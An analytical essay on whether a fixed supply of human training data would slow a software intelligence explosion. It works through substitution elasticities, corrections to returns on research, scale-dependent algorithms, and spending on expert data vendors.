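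A second estimate assumed that research depends more on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models than on compute as such. Models have grown so quickly that the price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. On this assumption, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour adds almost nothing without more experiments.

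The two results imply opposite forecasts. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1, an explosion requires a self-feedback elasticity above 1. With an elasticity that high, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Likewise, in the data example only the self-feedback of 0.3 remains near the ceiling, which is too weak to sustain any acceleration.

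Neither estimate is firm. Whitfill and Wu assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on press reports about OpenAI in 2024. Getting the ratio wrong would not affect the results if the true ratio was constant, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. They describe the attempt to measure σ as inconclusive. The first result also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way. The lower figure is on the complements side of 1, but too close to 1 to distinguish from it.

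### Is there an estimate for human data?

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate of ρ for human data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), a research agenda, leaves open whether data even fits a CES function, whether compute and labour can substitute for it, and whether the answer differs between pretraining and later fine-tuning. Companies do not publish which datasets they used together with model performance and revenue, so outsiders can't estimate the relationship directly.

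The closest measurement comes from *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which studies when a firm should automate a task such as sorting images. It uses fine-tuning experiments on image-recognition models to estimate how accuracy depends on data, training steps and model size. Each input has diminishing returns, so the cost of extra accuracy rises steeply. But the estimates concern adapting an existing model to one task and do not separate human data from synthetic data, so they provide little evidence about AI research with human data held fixed.

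Theory gives a reason to expect a negative ρ, at least for pretraining. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) starts from a standard scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from the compute and data that went into training it. The error is the sum of a part that no model can remove, a part that shrinks with compute and a part that shrinks with data:

error = E + a × compute^(−φ) + b × data^(−φ)

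Adding compute does not change the data term, so the error never falls below E plus that term. The paper notes that this amounts to a CES function with σ below 1. If capability is defined as the removable error raised to the power −1/φ, the formula becomes a CES function with ρ equal to −φ.

One fair objection to that last step is that nobody knows how prediction error translates into skill at AI research, and a small fall in error might bring a large gain in ability. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* allows for something similar by letting economic value rise faster than technical performance. That would raise the ceiling, perhaps a long way, but the ceiling would still be finite unless value grows without limit as error approaches its floor. The scaling law also describes a fixed training method. A better algorithm may increase how much a model learns from each example, which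 would shrink the data term too.

Past progress doesn't help much in estimating how well compute can replace data, because developers increased both together. If x and D both double, capability doubles in the CES formula for every value of ρ, so estimating ρ would require a period in which one grew without the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency to stay about constant, because each multiplication of training compute has brought steady gains in capability over many orders of magnitude. That record is weak evidence about what happens when human data is fixed, since most of it comes from a time when data was growing too.

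Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose tests that would isolate how much of the software gain comes from data. They also illustrate why the weights matter as much as ρ. If ρ is 0 but compute has a weight of about two-thirds in research, their estimate of the returns to research drops by a factor of about three, to below 1. A similar weight on human data would have a similar effect in the example above, and nobody has measured that weight either.

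### Algorithms that make data go further

The calculation so far assumes that better algorithms save compute but not data. The Epoch AI researchers who described most algorithmic progress as "data-augmenting" in 2024 were proposing a way out, and it changes the formula. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and B data efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from each example. With chips and human data both fixed at 1, capability becomes:

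C = (½ A^ρ + ½ B^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If B rises as fast as A, capability rises in proportion to A for every value of ρ, so the elasticity is 1, the ceiling disappears, and the total in the example is 2.3. A laboratory with a fixed stock of human data would then behave as though its stock were growing.

The loop can accelerate indefinitely without full compensation. Suppose that a 1% rise in A brings an s% rise in B. With a negative ρ, the elasticity of capability still falls over time, but towards s instead of zero. Acceleration in the example requires an elasticity above 0.35, so the loop accelerates indefinitely if s is at least 0.35, even if data and effective compute are strong complements.

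Acceleration lasts longer when s is smaller. If s is 0.2 and ρ is −0.2, it ends after a nearly 10,000-fold gain in efficiency instead of a 22-fold gain. If s is 0.2 and ρ is −1, it ends after a gain of about sixfold instead of 1.9-fold. In this example, how much data better algorithms save matters at least as much as ρ.

The case for a high s starts from Forethought's description of software progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. Forethought concludes that an explosion doesn't need a growing quantity of data. But researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by compute alone. If a laboratory trains an equally good model with half the compute, the new model may have read half as much text, or it may have read all the same text with a network half the size, which saves no data. Forethought itself finds it unclear how much less data language models need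 now than they used to to learn the same things, so s remains uncertain.

Past values may also understate what is possible. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs. One explanation is that some improvements work only at scale. Another, which economists call directed technical change, is that researchers looked for methods that suited the rapidly growing supply of chips, and would have found others if chips had been scarce. If the second explanation is right, an AI told to improve itself on fixed compute might find algorithms that make better use of small runs. The same could be true of data, as researchers had little reason to use web text sparingly while there was plenty more to collect. This extends the argument, though, and no experiment has tested it for human data.

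The gains would also depend on what is scarce, as in the compute dispute. Better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments of a given capability, but not more experiments near the size of its largest model, because that model benefits from the same improvement. Human data might work similarly. A more efficient learner gets more out of a stock of proofs or programs, but as it improves, fewer of them are hard enough to teach it something. If the stock contains nothing about some skill, learning more from each example doesn't help. Data-augmenting progress therefore helps more with a shortage of data than with gaps in what the data covers.

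### A constant handicap and a growing one

The formula treats data as a fixed stock that matters more as everything else grows. Forethought instead expects human data to stop helping AI research once AI surpasses human experts, which makes each later step harder by about the same factor. In its example, going from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI would take four months without a data shortage, and going from there to superintelligence would take one month. With the shortage, these steps might take six months and a month and a half, so the second would still be four times as fast as the first.

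Suppose that three equal improvements would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, each two-thirds as long as the one before. If a shortage makes every step 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months. Progress is slower, but each step still takes two-thirds as long as the one before. If instead the slowdown grows by half at each step, the steps take 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times as long as they would have, so all three last 18 months and progress no longer accelerates.

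| Effect of the data shortage | First step (months) | Second step | Third step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | Accelerates |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 18 | 12 | 8 | Accelerates |
| Handicap multiplies by 1.2 at each step | 14.4 | 11.5 | 9.2 | Accelerates less |
| Handicap multiplies by 1.5 at each step | 18 | 18 | 18 | Steady |
| Handicap multiplies by 2 at each step | 24 | 32 | 42.7 | Slows down |

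A growing handicap stops the acceleration only if it grows at least as fast as the loop speeds up. In the table, it would have to grow by a factor of 1.5 per step. In Forethought's example, where the second step takes a quarter as long as the first, it would have to quadruple. A strong loop can therefore keep accelerating despite a shortage that would stop a weak one from accelerating.

In the graph model, the same difference shows up in the elasticities. If each step is a doubling of efficiency, the undisturbed series corresponds to a total elasticity of about 1.58. A constant handicap slows every step without changing that total. A handicap that multiplies by 1.5 with each doubling lowers the total by 0.58, to exactly 1, the borderline between accelerating and slowing. The CES example with a negative ρ is a growing handicap of this kind. It has no effect at first, but with ρ at −0.2, research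 at a 22-fold gain is 1.6 times slower than it would be with ρ at 0, and the gap keeps widening.

Forethought also considers a case with the opposite effect, in which improving data becomes gradually harder as it approaches the human-quality ceiling, the best that experts and their work can supply. In that case, the growing difficulty has already been slowing progress for years, and forecasts that extend the trend assume that the slowdown will keep growing. If it stops growing once AI passes the ceiling, progress would accelerate faster than forecast. For instance, if the step times of 12, 8 and 5.3 months included a slowdown that grew by 10% a step, the steps would take 12, 7.3 and 4.4 months without that growth. Forethought leans towards a sudden change at the ceiling rather than a gradual one, because taking good data from people and creating it from scratch seem to be different kinds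 of work.

The handicap stays constant only if AI can replace what people used to supply, using resources that grow no faster than its own abilities. According to Transformer, some guesses put data generation at around 20% of compute. If that share stayed the same through the explosion, or rose once and then settled, the handicap would be constant. AI-made data would also have to improve along with the models that produce it, so that producing useful training data for a successor would be no harder for a model twice as good.

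The handicap would grow if each generation needed more of something that doesn't speed up with AI, such as human judgement or results from outside the laboratory. As the other steps in research got faster, waiting for these would take up a growing share of the total time. The handicap would also grow if producing data took a rising share of a fixed stock of chips. A share that started at 20% would reach 80% after two doublings, leaving little for anything else.

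If AI research lacks data that would take several years to produce, as Tom Reed argues, progress could still accelerate once the data existed, because a long delay doesn't necessarily become a growing constraint. His forecast and Forethought's would then differ greatly in timing but agree on the eventual shape of the progress curve.

Laboratories could not tell from the first slowdown whether the handicap was constant or growing. In the table, the first step takes 18 months whether the handicap stays at 1.5 or multiplies by 1.5 at each step. The second step takes 12 months if the handicap is constant and 18 if it is growing. Laboratories would need to compare equal improvements over at least two steps, while holding compute steady, to find out whether a shortage of human data had delayed the acceleration or ended it.

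## How far do forecasts shrink if past progress leaned on growing human data?

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion assume that automated researchers will improve AI software at least as effectively as human researchers have. If some of the past improvement came from human data that automated researchers couldn't supply, the forecasts start from too high a number. Davidson accepted this in a 2026 piece for Forethought, saying that many forecasts, including his own, extrapolate efficiency gains in language models, and that a large fraction of those gains may come from better data.

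With Davidson and Houlden's median *r* of 1.2, the software feedback loop stops accelerating if growing human data accounts for more than about 17% of past progress. Experiments suggest that better data produced well over 17% of recent pretraining gains, but much of that came from filtering web text, which AI could probably do without people.

### How better data gets counted as better algorithms

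Algorithmic efficiency rises when models need less compute to reach a given score. The measure doesn't distinguish between newer models learning more from the same text and their training text covering more of what the benchmark tests.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, thinks the second explanation covers most of the recent gains. He compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3, which have almost identical architectures and training setups. Qwen3 performs so much better that a model trained on Llama 2's data would need vastly more compute to match it. Llama 2's training data was mostly loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure.

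Millidge admits that he offers experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. He also thinks that true algorithmic progress has started to contribute more, through reinforcement learning and new network designs. His Qwen3 example doesn't show that progress depended on people, because much of the model's better data came from AI. The share of past progress that came from better data is therefore an upper limit on the share that an explosion would lose.

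Anson Ho reaches a similar view in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* by asking whether the measured gains are plausible. He estimates tenfold growth a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Tenfold growth implies a million-fold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs don't look very different. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gap.

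Some of this progress would not carry over to an explosion even though it needs no human data. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Efficiency estimates usually leave out the larger model's training compute, so distillation looks like a large gain. But as Ho notes, distillation doesn't help a laboratory surpass the best model it has already trained.

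### Experiments that vary data and algorithms separately

As a direct test, Millidge proposed training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, reports an experiment of this kind. It uses one publicly known model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered scrape of the web. The experimenters trained combinations of these with up to 10^19 calculations and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

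Moving from the 2019 to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 to the 2025 model recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Since *r* is measured in doublings, these gains count as about 3.6 doublings from data and about 1.9 from the recipe, so data accounts for roughly 65% of the doublings. The article describes the data gain as 3.24 times larger, which is the ratio of the two factors, not of the doublings.

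Even that share is uncertain, because the gains from data and recipe overlap. Changing both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying their separate effects would give. Data accounts for about 90% of the joint gain if it changes first, but about half if the recipe changes first.

The share also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the much smaller OpenWebText. The experimenters suggest that such varied material helps little on benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test of coding or problem-solving could rank the datasets differently, so the 65% may not hold for the skills that matter in AI research.

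The largest doubt is about scale, since today's frontier training runs use around ten million times more compute. Small models benefit from careful filtering because they have little capacity, while large models can absorb poor text along with the good. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, claims that filtering helps less as compute grows and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Many improvements to model design, by contrast, matter more in large runs or make them possible. Both effects would make data's share of progress smaller at the frontier.

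The experiment could also understate the share, because most of its datasets are selections from the same web archive and it did not test expert demonstrations, synthetic data or RL environments. Millidge considers these three kinds of data the most important to recent progress, and of the three, expert demonstrations most obviously depend on people.

### Correcting the returns to research

Let h be the share of past efficiency doublings that came from human data which automated researchers could not supply. Past research effort then produced only the remaining doublings, so the returns to research fall in proportion:

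corrected *r* = (1 − h) × *r*

Progress accelerates under full automation only if the corrected value is above 1, which requires *h* to be below 1 − 1/*r*. That break-even share is about 17% for Davidson and Houlden's median *r* of 1.2, 50% for an *r* of 2, and 72% for 3.6, the top of their range.

Davidson and Houlden assume a distribution that is uniform on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6. Applying the correction to the whole range gives the chance that progress accelerates at all.

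| Share of past progress lost (h) | *r* of 1.2 becomes | *r* of 2 becomes | *r* of 3.6 becomes | Chance that *r* is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 58% |
| 17% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 50% |
| One third | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 27% |
| 65% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 11% |
| 72% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0% |

A loss of 17% lowers the median *r* to the threshold but changes the overall forecast only modestly, because the uncertainty about *r* was already so large. A loss of half cuts the chance of acceleration by more than half. The table assumes that the lost data contributes nothing during the explosion, which is the assumption that shrinks the forecast most.

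Excluding people who worked on data from the count of research effort would not necessarily undo the correction. The calculation compares growth rates, so excluding them changes the result only if their number grew at a different rate from the rest of the research staff. If it grew faster, the remaining effort grew more slowly than the total, and the corrected *r* should be somewhat higher than in the table.

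The forecast also shrinks because progress would start at a slower pace, which the table doesn't show. Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, and then apply the speed-up from automation. If only half of those doublings counted, the starting pace would be one doubling every six months. In their simulation, halving the initial speed makes the whole explosion take twice as long, even if *r* is high enough for progress to accelerate.

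The case for applying the correction in full to Davidson and Houlden's *r* of 1.2 is less clear. They started from 1.4, a figure for image-recognition programs. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* studied a hundred such programs and estimated the contributions of algorithms, compute and data separately. It found that better algorithms alone were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. Davidson and Houlden use this nine-month figure in a later step. If the 1.4 is also based on it, that starting figure already excludes at least some of the contribution from data.

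Human data is more likely to have affected the estimate when they raised *r* from 2.8 to 4 to account for techniques applied after pretraining. These include fine-tuning, which often uses demonstrations and judgements from people. They later reduce *r* proportionally, so without this increase their final estimate would be about 0.83 instead of 1.2. If about half of the increase came from human data that AI could not replace, the final estimate would be 1. Their median forecast therefore depends on how much post-training gains relied on people, which the pretraining experiment does not measure.

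A faster estimate of software progress would raise *r*. With research effort tripling every year, Ho's estimate of tenfold annual progress gives an *r* of about 2.1 instead of 1. But if half of the doublings in that estimate came from human data, the remaining growth is about 3.2-fold a year, and *r* falls back almost to 1. Using the tenfold rate without subtracting the data share would credit algorithmic research with gains that came from data.

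### Data spending as a separate input

Herbie Bradley proposes modelling what laboratories spend on data as a separate input that has been growing, instead of leaving it inside software progress. This would make h something that researchers could estimate:

h = (effect of data spending on efficiency × growth of data spending) / growth of efficiency

The effect is an elasticity, the percentage rise in efficiency from a 1% rise in data spending, and both growth rates are in doublings a year. Millidge guesses that data spending grows three- to fourfold a year. If it triples each year while efficiency grows tenfold, h is about 17% with an elasticity of 0.35 and about 50% with an elasticity of 1.

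No one outside the AI companies can say which is closer. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a Forethought podcast episode with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, discusses why only those companies have the evidence that would settle such questions, and the case for making it public.

Counting all data spending this way would exaggerate the loss, because some of it pays for research that AI could do. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, observes that many past improvements to pretraining data look like choices that automated researchers could test by training models on different data. UltraFineWeb, for example, uses a classifier trained to predict which documents will improve a model. Automated researchers should be able to speed up the engineering and experiments needed to build it, although the experiments use compute.

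If data accounts for 65% of past progress, an *r* of 1.2 falls to 1, the break-even point, when AI cannot supply about a quarter of that data progress. An *r* of 2 falls to 1 when AI cannot supply about three quarters. The dispute over the data share therefore matters less than the one over how much of that share depends on people.

Nathan Lambert doubts that data work will be easy for AI. In *State of play of AI progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that much machine learning research consists of looking through data, developing intuitions and trying large experiments on a hunch. While building the open model Tülu 3, his team found that a small synthetic dataset for following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning. He thinks they found this by luck and could not have reached it by optimising a score. Laboratories also pay for new training data that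 closely resembles popular benchmarks, so rising scores partly reflect deliberate preparation for the test.

A commenter on Lambert's essay, defending the AI 2027 scenario, replied that AI able to outperform people at all AI research would also outperform them at messy data research. This is true by definition, so the remaining disagreement is about how long it will take to build such AI. But the reply addresses only skill at working with data. Even a very capable researcher can filter a fixed stock of web text only so far, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes the data gains it reports as using up a finite stock. Automated researchers might repeat six years of curation much faster, but they would also use up the stock sooner.

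Davidson objects that an explosion doesn't need more data, because software progress means getting the same result from less. A sceptic might reply that finding those improvements took ever more experiments, which required growing inputs. Davidson agrees that the experiments needed more compute, but says researchers can reuse the same data in each one. For example, a laboratory comparing a thousand optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training) can train a model with each one on the same text.

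This is a strong answer to a shortage of data quantity, but it applies less to quality, because the measured gains include the effect of replacing poor data with better data. Reusing a dataset in a thousand experiments doesn't improve it. Davidson grants that existing forecasts are too aggressive if quality becomes much harder to improve once an explosion starts.

David Rein notes that models of the explosion leave out AI becoming smarter, which points towards a higher *r*. A model that counts only the extra copies a lab can run underestimates the feedback.

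Rein's point applies less to Davidson and Houlden, who already doubled *r* to allow for smarter AI. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. Raising their *r* of 1.2 again for the same reason would count the gain twice.

### Algorithms that need larger training runs

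Past progress may have depended on growth in training compute as well as data. Some algorithms save the same proportion of compute at any scale, while scale-dependent algorithms save more as training runs grow. If an intelligence explosion begins with a fixed stock of chips, scale-dependent algorithms stop providing additional savings through larger training runs, though a laboratory keeps the savings they provide at its current scale.

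MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured how changes, mainly to model design, affected how well models predicted text. At around 10^15 calculations, the Transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM, an older type of network for processing sequences, to reach the same error. At 10^17, it needed about 28 times less. The paper extrapolated the advantage to about 91 times at the compute used for the first Transformer in 2017.

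They found a similar pattern for the Chinchilla scaling rule, which specifies how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. The rule makes almost no difference at 10^20 calculations, but reduces the compute needed by at least a factor of ten at the frontier.

As Forethought reports, the study estimates that efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, as training compute grew. With compute held at 10^18 calculations, the gain would have been only 155-fold. That is about 7 doublings instead of 14, or one every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the smaller gain came from the switch to the Transformer. Several other changes that together should have saved a factor of 3.5 saved only 1.3.

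Those numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at 10^18 calculations, so the estimates for frontier models extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude. The study also measured text prediction, which doesn't translate directly into usefulness, and took its adjustment for better data from earlier papers. Nobody has made a comparable measurement for reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward it, but says the evidence is inconclusive.

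If algorithmic progress would have been half as fast with constant training compute, *r* would also be half as large. Davidson considers it very plausible that this could block a software intelligence explosion. He classifies this effect as a compute limit because it follows from the assumption that compute barely grows, and would arise even with unlimited data.

Halving Davidson and Houlden's median from 1.2 to 0.6 would probably count part of the effect twice, because the 1.2 already includes a cut for the fixed scale of hardware. They made that cut by multiplying *r* by nine-sixteenths, the ratio of Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for image recognition to the 16 months that OpenAI found when it tracked a fixed level of capability. The cut is almost as large as the one Davidson discusses, though it comes from image recognition rather than language models.

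One can't simply subtract the data share and then halve the result, because better data and scale-dependent algorithms are partly competing explanations of the same measured progress. Ho adds that progress driven by data quality might not be limited by compute, for instance if AI could keep building better RL environments. This evidence made him think an explosion less likely, but he doesn't rule it out. He puts the chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year at about 15%.

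Scale dependence might even raise the estimate for an explosion that starts later. According to Forethought, each new level of compute may make new algorithms useful. A laboratory that began an explosion with 10^32 calculations per training run could find many algorithms that give no advantage in today's runs. Forecasts based on past progress would then be unreliable, and could be too high or too low.

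Bradley uses the term "scale-dependent data" where Davidson uses "scale-dependent algorithms". One reason to name data is that larger training runs have usually used more text as well as more compute, and the Chinchilla rule improves models by training them on more text. Davidson and Houlden cite a version of the rule with about 20 tokens for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), which means a run with 100 times the compute needs 10 times the tokens. The extra compute would bring the usual gains only if the laboratory had that extra text or something equally useful.

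While the stock of chips stays fixed, *r* is the same whether the gains from larger runs depend on compute alone or also on data, since those gains stop in either case. The distinction matters once a laboratory adds chips partway through the explosion. If compute is the only limit, the gains return as soon as the chips arrive, but if they also depend on data, they return only if the laboratory can find more data to train on.

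## Is the supply of human data really fixed?

The calculations so far have mostly treated human data as a stock that stops growing when the explosion begins. That is fairly accurate for public text, but the supply of data that laboratories order from experts grew quickly in 2026 because they paid for more of it. Spending more does less to shorten the time needed to collect data, and some human data takes longer to collect than an explosion would last, however much a laboratory spends.

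### Public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the growth of training sets with the amount of text people have made public. They forecast that if the growth continued, training sets would be about as large as that whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly sooner if laboratories trained models on more text than the most compute-efficient recipe calls for. They suggested that progress might continue through synthetic data, learning that carries over from fields with plentiful data, and more efficient use of data.

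The early end of that window has arrived. Companies keep their training sets secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them has reached the limit, but they can see that the companies have turned to other sources. Davidson, writing for Forethought, thinks a shortage of good internet data held back progress in 2025, while new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

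People keep writing new public text, but a laboratory can't pay the world to write faster, so the supply is effectively fixed during an intelligence explosion. This supply excludes private text, such as company documents, which already exists but can't be used without the owner's permission.

### What laboratories pay for data made to order

The best evidence on this market comes from Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and researchers to write and grade training tasks. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* drew on its financial documents. According to a summary by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. Its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and Dagens PS's *Så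 mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that it had passed $1 billion on that measure four months earlier. Mercor expects to reach $2.8 billion by the end of the year, which would be a marked slowdown in growth.

Mercor has probably grown faster than the market as a whole. Many laboratories stopped working with its rival Scale AI after Meta invested heavily in it, and *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes Mercor as a clear beneficiary. Other suppliers were already large. *Feeding the machine* gives reported 2024 revenues of $870 million for Scale AI and more than $1 billion for Surge AI. No public figure covers the whole market. Transformer puts outside spending on data at billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms,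 according to a Forbes report relayed by EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing gives the compute side of the comparison. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) uses the filing to estimate how much went to training, research and internal use, and Sacra, an investment research site, reports the total for the first nine months. For OpenAI, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs) gives all research and development spending, which includes more than compute.

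| Spending or revenue | Earlier period | Later period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all compute and infrastructure | $4.4 billion (January–September 2025) | $18.8 billion (January–September 2026) | 4.3 times |
| Anthropic, compute for training, research and internal use (estimate) | at least $1.2 billion (first half of 2025) | at least $5.9 billion (first half of 2026) | about 5 times |
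| OpenAI, all research and development | $7.8 billion (2024) | $19.2 billion (2025) | 2.5 times |
| Mercor, revenue | under $614 million (all of 2025) | $614 million (first half of 2026) | annual rate more than doubled |

Data spending therefore seems to be growing about as fast as compute spending, from a much lower level. This is roughly in line with Millidge's guess that it triples or quadruples every year, though one supplier's revenue isn't enough to confirm it. In the first half of 2026, Mercor earned about $560 million from AI model companies, less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone spent on research compute.

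AI labs may spend more on generating data with chips than on human data. One guess is that about 20% of compute goes to generating data. If that were right for Anthropic, it would have spent $1.2 billion on this in the first half of 2026 counting only research compute, or $1.8 billion counting all compute. That is two to three times what Mercor earned from all AI model companies together. But the guess has no published source, and the compute may be processing human data or replacing it.

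More spending doesn't always buy more useful data. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that in China a record of a user's behaviour sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of work for about 10,000 yuan. Model companies have started to check whether datasets are worth the price by comparing training results with and without them, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. The article also reports claims that some suppliers sell synthetic data with an expert's endorsement, so some of the spending on human data may be buying synthetic data instead.

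### Experts and the time they need

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand from AI laboratories is three to four times what his company can supply. He has an interest in making his product sound scarce, and the company's own figures suggest that it is not short of working hours. Mercor pays its experts over $4 million a day at an average of about $111 an hour, which buys about 36,000 hours of work. Spread over a network of more than 100,000 people, that is about 20 minutes each per day. If both Foody's claim and these figures are right, Mercor is short of particular people, or of suitable tasks for the rest.

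Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds RL environments for several leading laboratories. It makes environments that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in the material a model reads. Designing the tasks takes experienced attackers, and McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". Higher pay can draw such people away from other work, and rates for some specialists are already high. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, which relays a New York Times report, cites up to $1,000 an hour for partners in venture capital firms.

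Suppliers can add ordinary experts much faster, perhaps with some loss of quality. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. In the same article, a communications specialist on a project for a leading laboratory says the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task while the workforce tripled. McIntyre warns that if you go too fast, "you'll just produce slop".

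RL environments also take a minimum amount of time to build. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites Mechanize's account, in which one engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix one failure that the company has observed in a leading model. Hiring more engineers would produce more environments each week, but successive rounds are harder to speed up, because the next failure may appear only after the model has trained on the last batch. In Forethought's example, AI goes from somewhat superhuman to superintelligent in one month, which leaves time for about four such rounds if people build the environments.

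Experts also run out of things to teach. Al Bayan describes projects that shrink once a model has learned the skill, and a speech and language consultant who found that a model needed her much less after a few weeks of corrections. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who works for Surge AI, writes problems he believes no model will solve for two years, and that the latest ChatGPT then solves them in half an hour. In an announcement quoted in PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), Foody nevertheless argues that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models improve. Demand may grow even as experts run out of things to teach, if laboratories keep moving to harder tasks and new fields. But each move leaves fewer people who can help, so a constant number of experts may supply less and less useful data.

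### Recording people at work

Reed argues that for most work, the training data contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing it. Code is an exception, since the text of a program is the work itself. For other kinds of work, he compares training on this data to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. For example, a model can write persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion without playing it well.

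Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, developers with today's talent and compute would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make the same progress in coding. He thinks most other tasks are in that position now. Even ten billion hours is about five years of full-time work for a million people.

Davidson's estimate is less than a ten-thousandth of Reed's. He writes that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, an AI would have 300 years of experience within four months. Four months of work by 1,000 people is about 333 years, or roughly 700,000 working hours per job.

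The two figures assume different learners. Davidson's recordings would train an AI that learns at least as efficiently as a person, which he expects the explosion to produce. For such a learner, 333 years is about eight full careers. Reed's figure assumes today's methods. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likewise expects AI to need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" (step-by-step records of experts at work) in every field.

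Cost would not rule out Davidson's plan. At Mercor's average rate, 700,000 hours would cost about $77 million per job, or $77 billion for a thousand jobs. The real figure could be much lower, because employers already pay for the work the cameras would record.

The recordings total 333 years, but each one covers only four months of a person's work. A recording of an accountant from May to August doesn't include closing the year's books. A laboratory could cover every stage of a three-year project by recording people at different stages, but no recording would connect an early decision with its result three years later. Recording more people doesn't help with this, because each recording would need to be longer.

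Some jobs are held by fewer than 1,000 people, and following one person for four months gives an AI only four months of experience. Davidson acknowledges that an AI would have to learn skills specific to one role by following the person who holds it, as an apprentice would, and that this would be slower.

Cameras also miss much of what experts know, since they record actions rather than the reasons for them. Experts can narrate as they work, but they can't put all of their judgement into words. In McIntyre's experience, recordings of experts at work are likely to be too unstructured for current training methods, so somebody has to turn them into usable data first.

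In an example reported by Transformer, Reed imagines every employee at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering questions when the AI has trouble. He suspects that the AI would need months of this data to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that developers would then need more time to learn how to use the data. Davidson counts one round of collection, but three rounds of four months would take a year, not including training between them. Reed forecasts a delay of several years because of frictions like these.

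TSMC is a weak example for a software intelligence explosion, though, because the loop depends on skill at AI research, not on making more chips, and the people with that skill already work for the laboratories. A company with 1,000 researchers could collect Davidson's 333 years of research experience in four months without anyone else's permission. Many experiments also finish within that time. Judgement about which line of research will prove useful in two years is still hard to record, and the company would have to start recording before AI replaced those researchers.

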